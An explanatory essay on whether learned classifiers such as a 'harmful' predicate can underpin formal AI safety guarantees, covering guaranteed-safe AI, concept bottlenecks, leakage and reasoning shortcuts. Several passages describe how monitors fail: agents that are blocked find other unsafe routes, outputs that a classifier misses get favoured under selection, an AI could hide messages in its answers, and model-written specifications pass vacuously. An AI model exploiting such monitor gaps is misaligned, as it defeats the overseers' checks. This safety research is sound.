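# Can learned predicates such as "harmful" be trusted in AI safety guarantees?

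## Learned predicates and the safety designs that depend on them

In logic, a predicate is an expression that is true or false of a thing, such as "is red" or "is a prime number". A learned predicate is a trained model used in the same way. People give it a name ("harmful", "deceptive", "pedestrian present"), train it on examples, and then read its output as true or false, or as the probability that the name applies. Many AI safety designs contain at least one such model, and some include a mathematical proof that depends on it.

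The makers of a chat assistant might prove that it will never emit an output labelled "harmful". The proof may be quite easy if a short program runs every draft answer through a neural network and sends the answer to the user only when the network returns "not harmful". Anyone who can read the program can check that no answer labelled "harmful" gets out, whatever the assistant writes. But the user wants to know whether an answer could hurt somebody. The network learned the label from examples that annotators had marked, and the proof doesn't establish what it learned from them, or therefore what the label means.

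Here, H is the property that a name such as "harmful" ought to mean, and Ĥ is the learned predicate that stands in for it. The makers have a proof about Ĥ, but the user cares about H.

Several kinds of model can serve as Ĥ. A classifier assigns an input, such as a message or a photograph, to a category. A harm classifier labels prompts, answers or actions as harmful or harmless under some policy. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while producing an answer. Some systems use a general-purpose large language model as the classifier and ask it a yes/no question. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for AI agents, calls such questions "semantic predicates" and uses them for checks that ordinary code cannot make, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

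A monitor uses such a model to watch a system and intervene. The simplest kind filters a chatbot's responses through an unsafe-text classifier, which *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement of research priorities, lists as an example of conventional monitoring. Agents act by calling software tools, and monitoring them involves more steps. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that suspends a proposed tool call, works out the state that would result, and checks that state against a policy. The monitor then either commits the call or blocks it and sends the agent feedback.

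*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes neural guardrails, in which a learned judge vets the agent, from symbolic guardrails, which apply explicit rules by deduction. Neural guardrails make violations rarer but offer no guarantee, because nobody can reason formally about their behaviour. The question of what a predicate means is sharpest for designs that combine the two, using symbolic rules in which neural networks evaluate some of the terms.

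### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general statement of such a design. It is a position paper that defines a family of approaches under that name. It starts by arguing that testers who attack a model can show that it has failures, but not that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to come with a quantitative safety guarantee and an argument that outsiders can audit, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have to provide.

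Three components produce the guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. It returns a set rather than a single distribution so that the modellers can express uncertainty about the probabilities. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable by giving every pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody gets injured. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds the value, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range that society has decided to permit.

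The guarantee therefore holds only relative to the world model and the specification. Song and colleagues likewise note that formal verification in general gives certainty only under stated assumptions, and in 2025 they judged that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about frontier systems. They also distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets the needs of the people it is for. A gap between Ĥ and H is a validation problem, so it can remain after verification succeeds.

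Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would grant if somebody managed to build it.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is none |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A black-box AI system interprets a specification in natural language |
| 3 | People write formal specifications by hand, for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
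| 4 | Logic at the top level, with uninterpreted neural components that bind human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | AI composes the specification from parts, and humans audit all the parts |
| 6 | People write formal specifications by hand, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | The specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

Learned predicates fit most naturally at Level 4. Suppose a car must brake when a pedestrian is present in its lane. Engineers can define "brake" from wheel speed and "lane" from a map, but nobody can write down the arrangements of pixels that make up a pedestrian. So the rule uses the term "pedestrian present", and a neural network supplies its value. The term is "uninterpreted" in the sense that nobody has to explain how the network gets from the pixels to the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues say this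 lets designers learn the semantics of concepts that are hard to specify by hand.

At level 3, designers use only properties that they can specify without learned predicates. The paper's examples of tractable tasks include machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. At level 5, humans have audited every part. Level 4 is the lowest level that applies formal logic to a broad human concept, but it relies on an unaudited network to define that concept. Even if the logic is flawless, the specification may therefore describe something slightly different from what its writers intended.

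The world model can also be learned, and a separate scale from 0 to 5 covers the options. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned generative model of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have built by hand. At level 3, machine learning may help to generate the causal models, but human experts audit them fully. Level 4 requires formally verified abstractions of physical law. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a sufficiently accurate model entirely by hand for a system that deals with human users or a whole economy, which pushes practical designs towards the learned levels.

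They acknowledge that "harmful" is hard to formalise, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many different facts about the world, so a robust formalisation needs a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way of extracting beliefs from a black box. They also call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree.

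An appendix defines harm in terms of causal models, though only as a starting point. An event causes harm if it brings about an outcome whose utility is below some default level and an alternative event would have brought about a better one. This definition is precise once someone has supplied the utilities and the default, which is the hard part. In practice, people use proxies that are easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can closely match our judgements of harm in ordinary situations but diverge from them once a capable system optimises against it (Goodhart's law), so a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable.

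### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers in interpretable machine learning have studied a smaller version of this arrangement for years, for reasons that have little to do with guarantees. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts its final label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who grades the severity of arthritis in a knee and wants to know whether the model detected a bone spur, and whether its grade would change if it had not.

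The model has two parts. A concept encoder *g* maps the input *x*, here an X-ray, to predicted concepts *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. A final head *f* maps those to the predicted label *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*), the grade. The training data carry both the true concepts *c* and the true label *y*. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the pair:

- Independent training chooses *g* to minimise ConceptLoss(*g*(*x*), *c*) and, separately, chooses *f* to minimise LabelLoss(*f*(*c*), *y*). The head learns from true concepts and meets predicted ones only at test time.
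- Sequential training obtains *g* in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses *f* to minimise LabelLoss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), so that the head learns from the encoder's actual output, mistakes included.
- Joint training chooses both at once, to minimise LabelLoss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ · ConceptLoss(*g*(*x*), *c*), where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

As λ shrinks towards zero, joint training turns into ordinary end-to-end training, in which nothing ties the middle layer to the named concepts. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training. Only the concept annotations shape the encoder under independent and sequential training, but under joint training the final label does too. The concept scores then pick up any information that helps predict the label, whether or not it relates to the concept. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*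 (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because the concepts the head receives in use differ from those it was trained on. The paper describes sequential training as a compromise.

Koh and colleagues tested all three training regimes on 36,369 data points from knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models had a root mean square error of 0.418 in the grade, against 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the independent and sequential models about 24%. Letting the label reshape the concepts therefore lowered the error rate by about four percentage points. Yet the error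 rate on the concepts was almost the same under every regime, at 3.1% for joint training and 3.4% for the other two. Slightly better concepts may account for part of the gain, but someone who looked only at concept accuracy would hardly have noticed a difference between the regimes.

Models can also pass concepts to the head in different forms. A hard concept is either 0 or 1, while a soft concept is a score, such as a probability of 0.73. Some models pass logits, which are scores with no upper or lower limit. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard" only for models that combine yes-or-no concepts with independent training, and "soft" only for jointly trained models that pass probabilities.

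Safety engineers have a good reason to prefer soft scores to yes-or-no labels, because rounding discards uncertainty that the policy needs. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent is about to send an outside service text that draws on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates the probability that each message contains protected information at 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that rounds each score at 0.5 labels neither message sensitive and allows the call. But the probability that at least one message is sensitive is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70, so a monitor that keeps the scores and applies the same threshold at the end blocks the call. However, a score with many decimals can also carry information other than uncertainty.

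A level 4 specification is structured like a concept bottleneck, with neural predicates as the encoder and logical rules as the head. The one real difference is that people write the head by hand, so normally no training signal passes from the final verdict back to the predicates. This makes it closest to independent training, unless the designers train the whole system end to end through its rules.

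### Error, leakage and wrong grounding

A learned predicate can fail to match its name in different ways, which require different tests and remedies. The simplest is error, where Ĥ and H differ in value, as when a smoke alarm that is supposed to mean "fire" goes off over burnt toast.

In the scheme of Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an engineer runs a detector on a representative set of examples with known answers, counts the failures, and converts the count into an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. A detector with no failures in 1,000 independent trials gets a bound of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The monitor's guarantee takes such bounds as given. It also assumes that an attacker cannot raise the detector's failure rate, an assumption the paper leaves others to check.

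Leakage is information in a predicate's output about the task or other concepts, beyond what the intended property carries. For example, a teacher might mark spelling out of 100, with 50 to pass, and slightly raise the marks of children with neat handwriting. Even if every pass and fail is correct, a colleague who sees only the spelling marks could make a fair guess at who writes neatly.

Parisini and colleagues define leakage through mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A learned concept leaks if it shares more information with the final label than the true concept does. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for spread, so training may encode signs of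 it in the score for grade. Replacing a predicted concept value with the true one is called an intervention. When a doctor intervenes to correct the grade, she also removes the hidden information about spread, and the recommendation shifts for reasons that have nothing to do with grade.

The remaining kind of departure is wrong grounding, in which a predicate gives right answers on familiar data by tracking a different property. Someone who judges whether the neighbours are home by the car in their drive may be right for years, until the neighbours take the train. Something similar may explain why, in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), safety classifiers flagged 92 to 98% of robot instructions that stated a harm bluntly, but all except one flagged no more than 2% of those that only implied it. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when a system that learns its concepts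 only from rules and final labels settles on wrong concepts that still produce the right labels.

Error, wrong grounding and leakage can occur separately. The teacher leaks information without making errors, and the person watching the drive makes no errors as long as the neighbours keep their habits. A test set with correct answers measures error directly, but it exposes wrong grounding only if it includes cases where the intended property and the learned one differ. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. The test can miss leakage altogether, because it compares the model's answers with the correct ones and doesn't check what else the scores contain.

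### Where the predicate sits

How much any of this matters depends on what the rest of the design does with the predicate's output.

The assistant from the beginning uses its predicate, Ĥ, as a final gate that determines whether an output is released. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more ambitious gate, a system called Scientist AI that would estimate the probability that another AI's action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives theorems about a similar gate, a guardrail that withholds a prediction if making it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by at least a set amount compared with saying nothing. The theorems bound the probability that training yields a predictor that is dangerous despite the guardrail.

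Both proposals address the vagueness of "harm". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, people decide in natural language which events are harmful, and the system considers several interpretations of their words so that it can err on the side of caution. This is better than using a single trained label, but it helps only if at least one interpretation is close to what people meant and is given enough weight.

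In other designs the predicate is a state label inside a world model. Researchers who give formal tasks to learning agents usually describe the environment as a set of states, actions and transition probabilities, plus a labelling function that says which propositions hold ("door open", "pedestrian present"). The task specification mentions only the propositions, so errors in the labelling function carry over into the specification. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) observes that the vast majority of work in this area ignores these errors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) replaces the perfect labelling function with one that returns a probability for each proposition, which covers sensor noise. It is harder to deal with probabilities that systematically track the wrong property. *Foundation World Models for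 Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction over it for the verifier to work on. Learned labels would connect the model to the abstraction. A planner that searches such a model for states with favourable labels subjects those labels to the kind of optimisation that Goodhart's law describes.

Several rules can also share a predicate. *AutoSpec* (2026) builds safety rules for agents from a common library, with 16 to 24 predicates in each application domain. Sharing saves work, but one mistake in a predicate can defeat several rules at once. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two independent safeguards that each fail once in *n* cases fail together only once in *n*² cases. Rules that share a predicate may fail together more often than that. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute bounds that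 hold whatever the correlations between predicates.

The effect of an error also depends on where the predicate appears in a rule. *AutoSpec* allows conjunctions, alternatives and exceptions, and an exception reverses which kind of error is dangerous. If a rule blocks every data transfer unless the recipient is authorised, wrongly labelling a recipient "authorised" allows a transfer that should be blocked, whereas wrongly labelling data "sensitive" in the main clause of a similar rule only blocks a harmless transfer. *Sapien* uses this by allowing a semantic predicate only to narrow what the deterministic code already permits. In its example, a user asks the agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. An attacker who fools the judge can get a false summary through, but the email still goes only to Alice.

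## What a proof about a learned predicate says about the world

The makers of the chat assistant have proved that it never releases an output labelled "harmful". A short calculation connects that proof to what the user cares about. Let P be the probability over the outputs that the assistant actually releases. The network either flags a harmful output or misses it, and never does both, so the two probabilities add up:

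P(H) = P(H and Ĥ) + P(H and not Ĥ)

The outputs that are both harmful and flagged are a subset of the flagged ones, so P(H and Ĥ) is at most P(Ĥ). Putting in the larger quantity gives an upper bound:

P(H) ≤ P(Ĥ) + P(H and not Ĥ)

A verifier can prove that the gate makes P(Ĥ) zero. The user's entire risk is then the miss probability, P(H and not Ĥ), which is the probability that a released output is harmful and the network missed it. No verifier can compute this without a definition of H, and the makers used a network because they didn't have one. They have to estimate the miss probability by asking people to judge samples of outputs.

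The miss probability also depends on the assistant, because P ranges over released outputs. A change in what the assistant writes, or in how it chooses between drafts, can raise the miss probability even if the network and the proof don't change.

### How selection raises the miss probability

Suppose the assistant produces 1,000,000 candidate outputs, of which 10,000 are harmful. The network flags 9,800 of those, misses 200 and raises no false alarms. The gate lets 990,200 outputs through, of which 200 (about 0.02%) are harmful. Most people would call this a very good classifier.

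Now suppose the assistant also scores each output on how well it does the task, and sends users only the top 1% of those that pass the gate, or 9,902 outputs. If all 200 misses are among them, about 2% of what users receive is harmful, which is a hundred times the earlier share and twice the share among the candidates before any filtering. The proof still holds, because the assistant sent nothing labelled "harmful".

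This is the worst case. If the task score were unrelated to harm, only about two of the 200 misses would be in the top 1%, and the share would stay at 0.02%. In general, keeping a fraction *s* of the passing outputs can multiply the share of misses by at most 1/*s*. If misses always scored highest, an assistant that sends the best of 1,000 passing drafts would send a harmful one about 18% of the time, and about 87% of the time with 10,000 drafts.

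There is reason to expect some correlation between misses and high scores. A sales message containing a convincing lie may sell more than an honest one. The gate removes only the lies that the network detects, so the remaining lies keep that advantage. Training can have a similar effect. If developers reward the assistant for finished tasks but not for blocked outputs, training favours outputs that get past the network and finish the task, whether or not they are harmful.

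Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this when they discuss Goodhart's law. Partly in response, they require a safety specification to have a maximum, so that a system that satisfies it completely gains nothing by going further. That helps against a system that would otherwise drive a safety score to absurd extremes, but not in the example, where the assistant satisfies the specification completely and the pressure comes from the task score.

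Agents under a monitor show something similar. Dantas and Nowroozi (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review research on specifying and enforcing safety for agents built on language models. They report a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that carry out transactions with tools. The safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes. The 5% also reflects tasks that agents got wrong, so it doesn't give the monitor's miss probability. But an agent that tries something else when blocked will produce a different mix of actions from the one on which the monitor was measured.

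The effect grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. The same arithmetic applies to labels. If ε is 0.02%, the probability that the assistant releases no harmful output in 100 is at least 98%. If ε is 2%, that lower bound falls to 13%. The value of ε has to hold for the outputs or states that the system actually reaches (and, strictly, at each step given that the earlier ones went well). Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should assume a shift in conditions, since powerful AI is likely to create situations without precedent.

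Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI have a proposal that bears on selection, though they make it to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers. They would require a proof that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline. Where requiring a unique answer is impractical, designers can limit the choice. A system that picks from *k* passing drafts, produced by a process it doesn't influence, can raise the miss probability at most *k*-fold. The uniqueness requirement suits problems with a definite solution much better than requests for advice, which usually have many acceptable answers.

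### Gates, state labels and shared terms

The calculation so far treats the predicate as a final gate, where misses matter most. False alarms make the product worse but seldom hurt anyone, unless stopping is itself dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving isn't safe, so such a system needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state.

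Leakage does little direct damage to a gate, because the gate only compares the score with a threshold and passes on yes or no, whatever extra information the score carries. The teacher whose spelling marks also reveal neat handwriting still passes and fails the right children. Leakage can matter indirectly if developers use the raw score to train the assistant, or if somebody moves the threshold into a range where handwriting decides who passes.

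When another learned component uses the score, its behavior can depend on more than whether the label is correct. Suppose a car's planner is a trained network that takes the "pedestrian present" score as an input. With nobody on the road, the score is about 0.03 in dry weather and 0.08 in the wet, because reflections look slightly like legs. Both labels are correct at any sensible threshold. But the planner may learn to slow down at 0.08, because that score goes with longer braking distances. If engineers later fit a better camera, which gives 0.03 on an empty road in any weather, the car no longer slows down in the rain, even though every pedestrian label is still correct and the engineers changed nothing called "wet".

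A verifier can go wrong here in a way that one can state exactly. Verification is much easier in an abstract model that merges all states with the same labels into one. Such a model gives the right probabilities for the planner's behaviour only if the planner depends on the state through the labels alone:

P(action | label, road surface) = P(action | label)

Leakage breaks this equation. One way to avoid the problem is to prove that the planner is safe for every score from 0 to 1 on every road surface, because leaked information then cannot take the planner outside the cases that the proof covers. That is harder to prove, and the proof may fail for a planner that is safe in practice, because it must also cover combinations of score and surface that never occur.

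*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe, since errors in observations and remembered state can spread into decisions and persist when the model updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* notes that researchers can already learn world models whose abstraction error they can measure, and that a verifier could take this error into account. This partial remedy would help establish that the abstract model predicts well, but a label can predict well without tracking what it names. For example, "pedestrian" might track reflective clothing and still forecast traffic accurately in a city where most walkers wear it.

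When several rules share a learned predicate, the same error can be harmless in one rule and dangerous in another. Suppose a hospital robot's predicate "patient asleep" actually detects closed eyes. One rule tells the robot to dim the lights when a patient is asleep, which does no harm if the patient is awake and resting with closed eyes. Another rule tells it to call a nurse if a patient doesn't respond, unless the patient is asleep. An unconscious patient also has closed eyes, so the robot calls nobody. Likewise, a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights does no damage until some rule treats the two differently.

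A rule gives a wrong verdict only if the predicate is wrong and the rule's verdict in that state depends on it. Each rule therefore has its own miss probability, even when all the rules use the same network. If the dimming rule works faultlessly for a year, that is no evidence that the rule about nurses is safe. Designers who add a rule to an existing library have to validate the old predicates again for the new use, and the proof that the combined rules are consistent does not indicate that this is necessary.

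### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI mostly focus on this gap between the formal statement and the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes what people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality, and sees a substantial difficulty in every gap between one and the next. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the methods used. But he thinks that dividing the problem into a world model, a specification, and a verifier has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

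Other critics compare the proposals with what engineers verify today. Engineers used a verification tool to check the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. This gave them a guarantee about bugs in the code, but not about the landing. The critics expect the same limits for AI, with proofs about programs and simplified models but at best estimates of physical outcomes. The bound above supports this expectation, because adding a term proved to be zero to an estimated term still gives an estimate.

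These critics also argue that the threats people fear most are the hardest to specify, and their example, misinformation, is particularly difficult for learned predicates. A genuine photograph can mislead when somebody posts it with a false caption. Similarly, whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on what the recipient does with it, and the answer doesn't contain that information. If a text is harmful in one use out of fifty, labeling it either "harmful" or "harmless" will be wrong for some uses. Better training cannot remove this error. Designers can only give the predicate more information or have it return a probability.

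Defenders reply that a model must be sound but need not be complete. A model that only bounds the temperature below 50 degrees leaves out nearly everything else about the temperature, but it may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. When designers cannot predict something, they let the model include every possibility and have the verifier check them all. Defenders also say that a specification can mark out regions of the state space that the system must not enter, which requires far less than a theory of what humans want. In some systems, designers need not specify safety in full. They can verify that a simple backup controller could still take over within the next step or two, and switch to it just before that stops being true.

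Dalrymple and colleagues add that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can object. This is a fair answer to the general complaint, but a weaker one when the specification contains neural predicates. The assumption "this network recognises harm" is explicit, but to challenge it an outsider has to find out what the network actually recognises, and the specification doesn't show that.

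They also recommend checking at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate, so that the system can switch to something simpler. This should catch many errors in dynamics, such as brakes that are weaker than the model assumes, but it may not catch a wrongly grounded predicate. If the model predicts "no pedestrian" and the network outputs "no pedestrian" while somebody is crossing, the monitor detects no mismatch. To catch this error, it needs another source of evidence, such as a different type of sensor.

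The two sides are closer than the title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk suggests. The defenders concede that their approach is not promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. They recommend it for problems with a solid scientific basis, such as running an electrical grid or a supply chain. Critics still doubt that such domains include the main dangers. For instance, the defenders want to contain systems capable of exploiting human psychology, and critics ask how anyone would write a specification that prevents this. The defenders have not published one, though the critics have shown only that writing it looks very hard.

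### Asking less of the learned predicate

If nobody can prove what a learned "harmful" predicate means, designers can try to write specifications that depend on it less or not at all. Several published methods do this, and they differ a good deal in which hazards they can express.

Dalrymple and colleagues take the idea of a system-level specification from Sanjit Seshia and others. In automatic emergency braking, for example, engineers can require the whole car to keep a minimum distance from every object, even though they cannot specify what it means for the vision network to be correct. They then use this requirement to work out what the network has to get right. Mislabelling a cyclist as a pedestrian makes no difference if the car brakes for both, but missing a cyclist ten metres ahead does.

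The network can still miss things, and engineers still need some model of how often. But because the hazard is now a distance, they can measure failures with a tape measure or a second sensor and needn't argue over what a word means. System-level specifications can express collisions, overheating, loss of power and other hazards that appear as physical quantities. For a chatbot that gives bad advice, the corresponding quantity would be the effect on somebody's life, which is no easier to define than "harmful".

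Another option is a conservative condition, one that is sufficient for safety without being necessary. Call the condition C. If harm can never occur while C holds, then P(H and C) is zero and the bound becomes

P(H) ≤ P(not C)

The claim that C rules out harm has replaced the miss probability. Dalrymple and colleagues mention conditions such as the AI having no incentive to influence any part of the external world. Defenders of the approach offer a more concrete condition, that DNA synthesis machines refuse any viral sequence that codes for a protein able to get the virus into a human cell. They accept that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The condition is plausible as a safeguard against infection, but critics point out that somebody might also do damage by using gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell, so it doesn't rule out harm from DNA in general.

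A simpler version is a list of permitted outputs. A biosafety board approves certain sequences, and the machine makes only those. The board judges harm in advance, so the machine only has to compare strings. This works when there are few enough useful outputs for a board to examine.

Lowering a harm classifier's threshold until it blocks almost anything suspicious is not enough to show that it is conservative in this sense. The classifier will miss fewer harmful cases, but C has to exclude every one, and a low threshold gives no reason to believe that it does. If misses fall from 200 to 20, selection can still favor those 20.

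The most complete way to avoid learned predicates is to verify a narrow property of hardware or software. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, as well as the secure logins and DNA synthesisers of their level 3. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify such a property for the software framework through which an AI agent acts. The agent cannot access files or a network directly. It sends the framework a typed action, such as "read this file", which the framework carries out or rejects.

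Moon and Varshney model the AI as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted types. They prove that the framework enforces its policy for every action the procedure could return, and a program called Dafny checks the proof. In their example, the agent can read only files inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof doesn't refer to the AI's training or intentions, so a more capable model is no more able to break the policy through this interface than a random-number generator. Selecting among many actions doesn't help a clever system either, because the policy has no misses to find.

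The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface and the policy captures what its writers meant. The permitted actions must also be narrow, because an agent that may run arbitrary shell commands can do nearly anything inside one permitted action. Under these conditions, the method can express unauthorised network connections, theft of a model's weights, irreversible payments, deletion of files and tampering with monitoring systems. Moon and Varshney say it cannot express truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because those depend on what the AI's words mean. If an agent has permission to email a customer, the verifier cannot distinguish a polite reply from a threat.

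Level 5 of the scale, where AI composes a specification from parts and humans audit every part, is more ambitious. It can in principle cover any hazard that people know how to break down into readable conditions, such as a drug dose above the maximum for the patient's weight, or a payment without two approvals. How well it works depends heavily on the audit. Dantas and Nowroozi report that on one benchmark, language models translating ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, got the meaning right in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations.

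Moon and Varshney found a subtler failure when they had language models write the specifications for their own proofs by filling in a template of properties. They tried this on two agent programs, one of which had important actions that matched no field in the template. When the language model could see that program's code, it left the nearest field empty. A rule about every entry in an empty record is automatically true, so Dafny accepted the proof even though those actions were unmonitored. The specification also passed three automatic quality checks that Moon and Varshney had designed. They recommend adding a check that every safety property applies to at least one thing. A human auditor might well have noticed the problem, but would have had to look for what was missing as well as read what was there.

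Auditing also requires parts that a person can read. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that a physicist could typically program the algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. Some harms can be written out explicitly, as the rocket algorithm can. But breaking down "threatening", "humiliating" or "takes advantage of a lonely person" soon leads to something that people recognise and cannot write down, so the designers have to put a neural network back in.

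Finally, designers can use several learned predicates instead of one. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them. This can express everything that a single learned predicate can, including harmful advice and deception, and it is a sensible way to handle disagreement about edge cases. But if the verifier averages the specifications, the correct one may have little effect on the result. Suppose the correct reading of "harm" has a weight of 5%. An action that is certain to be harmful on that reading and harmless on all the others then has an average harm probability of only 0.05. A stricter design blocks any action that at least one predicate flags, so the miss probability includes only the cases that all of them miss.

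How much additional networks help depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose two networks each miss 200 of the 10,000 harmful outputs. About four outputs get past both if their misses are independent, but all 200 do if both networks learned the same wrong property. Networks trained on the same annotated examples are likely to share some mistakes, so adding a third or a tenth network trained on those examples may change very little.

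## Theoretical results on whether training data can fix a predicate's meaning

Networks trained on the same examples can all learn the same wrong property if the examples fit it as well as they fit the right one. More examples of the same kind don't help. Theorists have worked out when this happens for neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network supplies the values of named concepts and logical rules turn those values into a decision. A level 4 specification has the same structure. The theory mostly covers systems that learn from decisions alone, with no examples showing what each concept's name refers to, because labeling every concept is expensive.

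*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this theory and introduces it with the example of a self-driving car. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and it learns from dashcam images marked "stop" or "go". Suppose it learns a "red light" predicate that fires for both red lights and pedestrians, and a "pedestrian" predicate that never fires. The car still stops whenever it should, so training does not correct the predicates. Engineers then put the same network in an ambulance and add a rule that lets it proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. When someone steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the ambulance keeps driving.

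The original rule and the labels were correct. Training on images of every combination of pedestrians and lights would not have helped, because the correct network and the faulty one make the same decision on all of them.

Agents that learn from rewards can have the same problem. Marconato and colleagues describe an agent that must collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door, while avoiding lava. Because the order of the two objects doesn't matter, the agent may learn to label the gem "pickaxe" and the pickaxe "gem". The swap causes no errors in this task, but it would if somebody reused the labels for a task that needs only one of the objects.

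### Counting the possible meanings

The true concepts in an image are *g* = (*g*₁, *g*₂), where *g*₁ is 1 if there is a pedestrian and *g*₂ is 1 if there is a red light. A concept extractor *f* maps the image to predicted concepts, and a rule layer β maps those to a decision. For the car, β(*c*₁, *c*₂) = *c*₁ OR *c*₂, where 1 means "stop".

If the extractor makes the same prediction for all images with the same true concepts, a map α from true concepts to predicted ones summarises what it has learned. The intended map is α(*g*) = *g*. A reasoning shortcut is any other map that preserves every decision in the training data:

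β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* that occurs in training

Two yes-or-no concepts make four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps α. Suppose the training data include all four combinations and the network can learn any map. Only (0,0) leads to "go", so α must send (0,0) to itself. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", so α can send each of them to any of the three. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is correct. In general, *M* combinations that lead to the same decision multiply the count by *M*^*M*.

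Correct concept labels reduce the number. The last column below counts the remaining maps on which the pedestrian predicate, taken alone, is always right.

| Combinations with correct concept labels | Maps left | Maps left with a correct pedestrian predicate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 4 |
| (1,0) | 9 | 2 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 3 | 2 |
| (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

With two combinations labelled, the network correctly classifies every image that contains only a pedestrian or only a red light. But on one of the three remaining maps, it classifies an image with both as containing only a red light. An ambulance that used this network and was allowed to run red lights would drive at a pedestrian when the light is red, although it would stop for one when the light is green.

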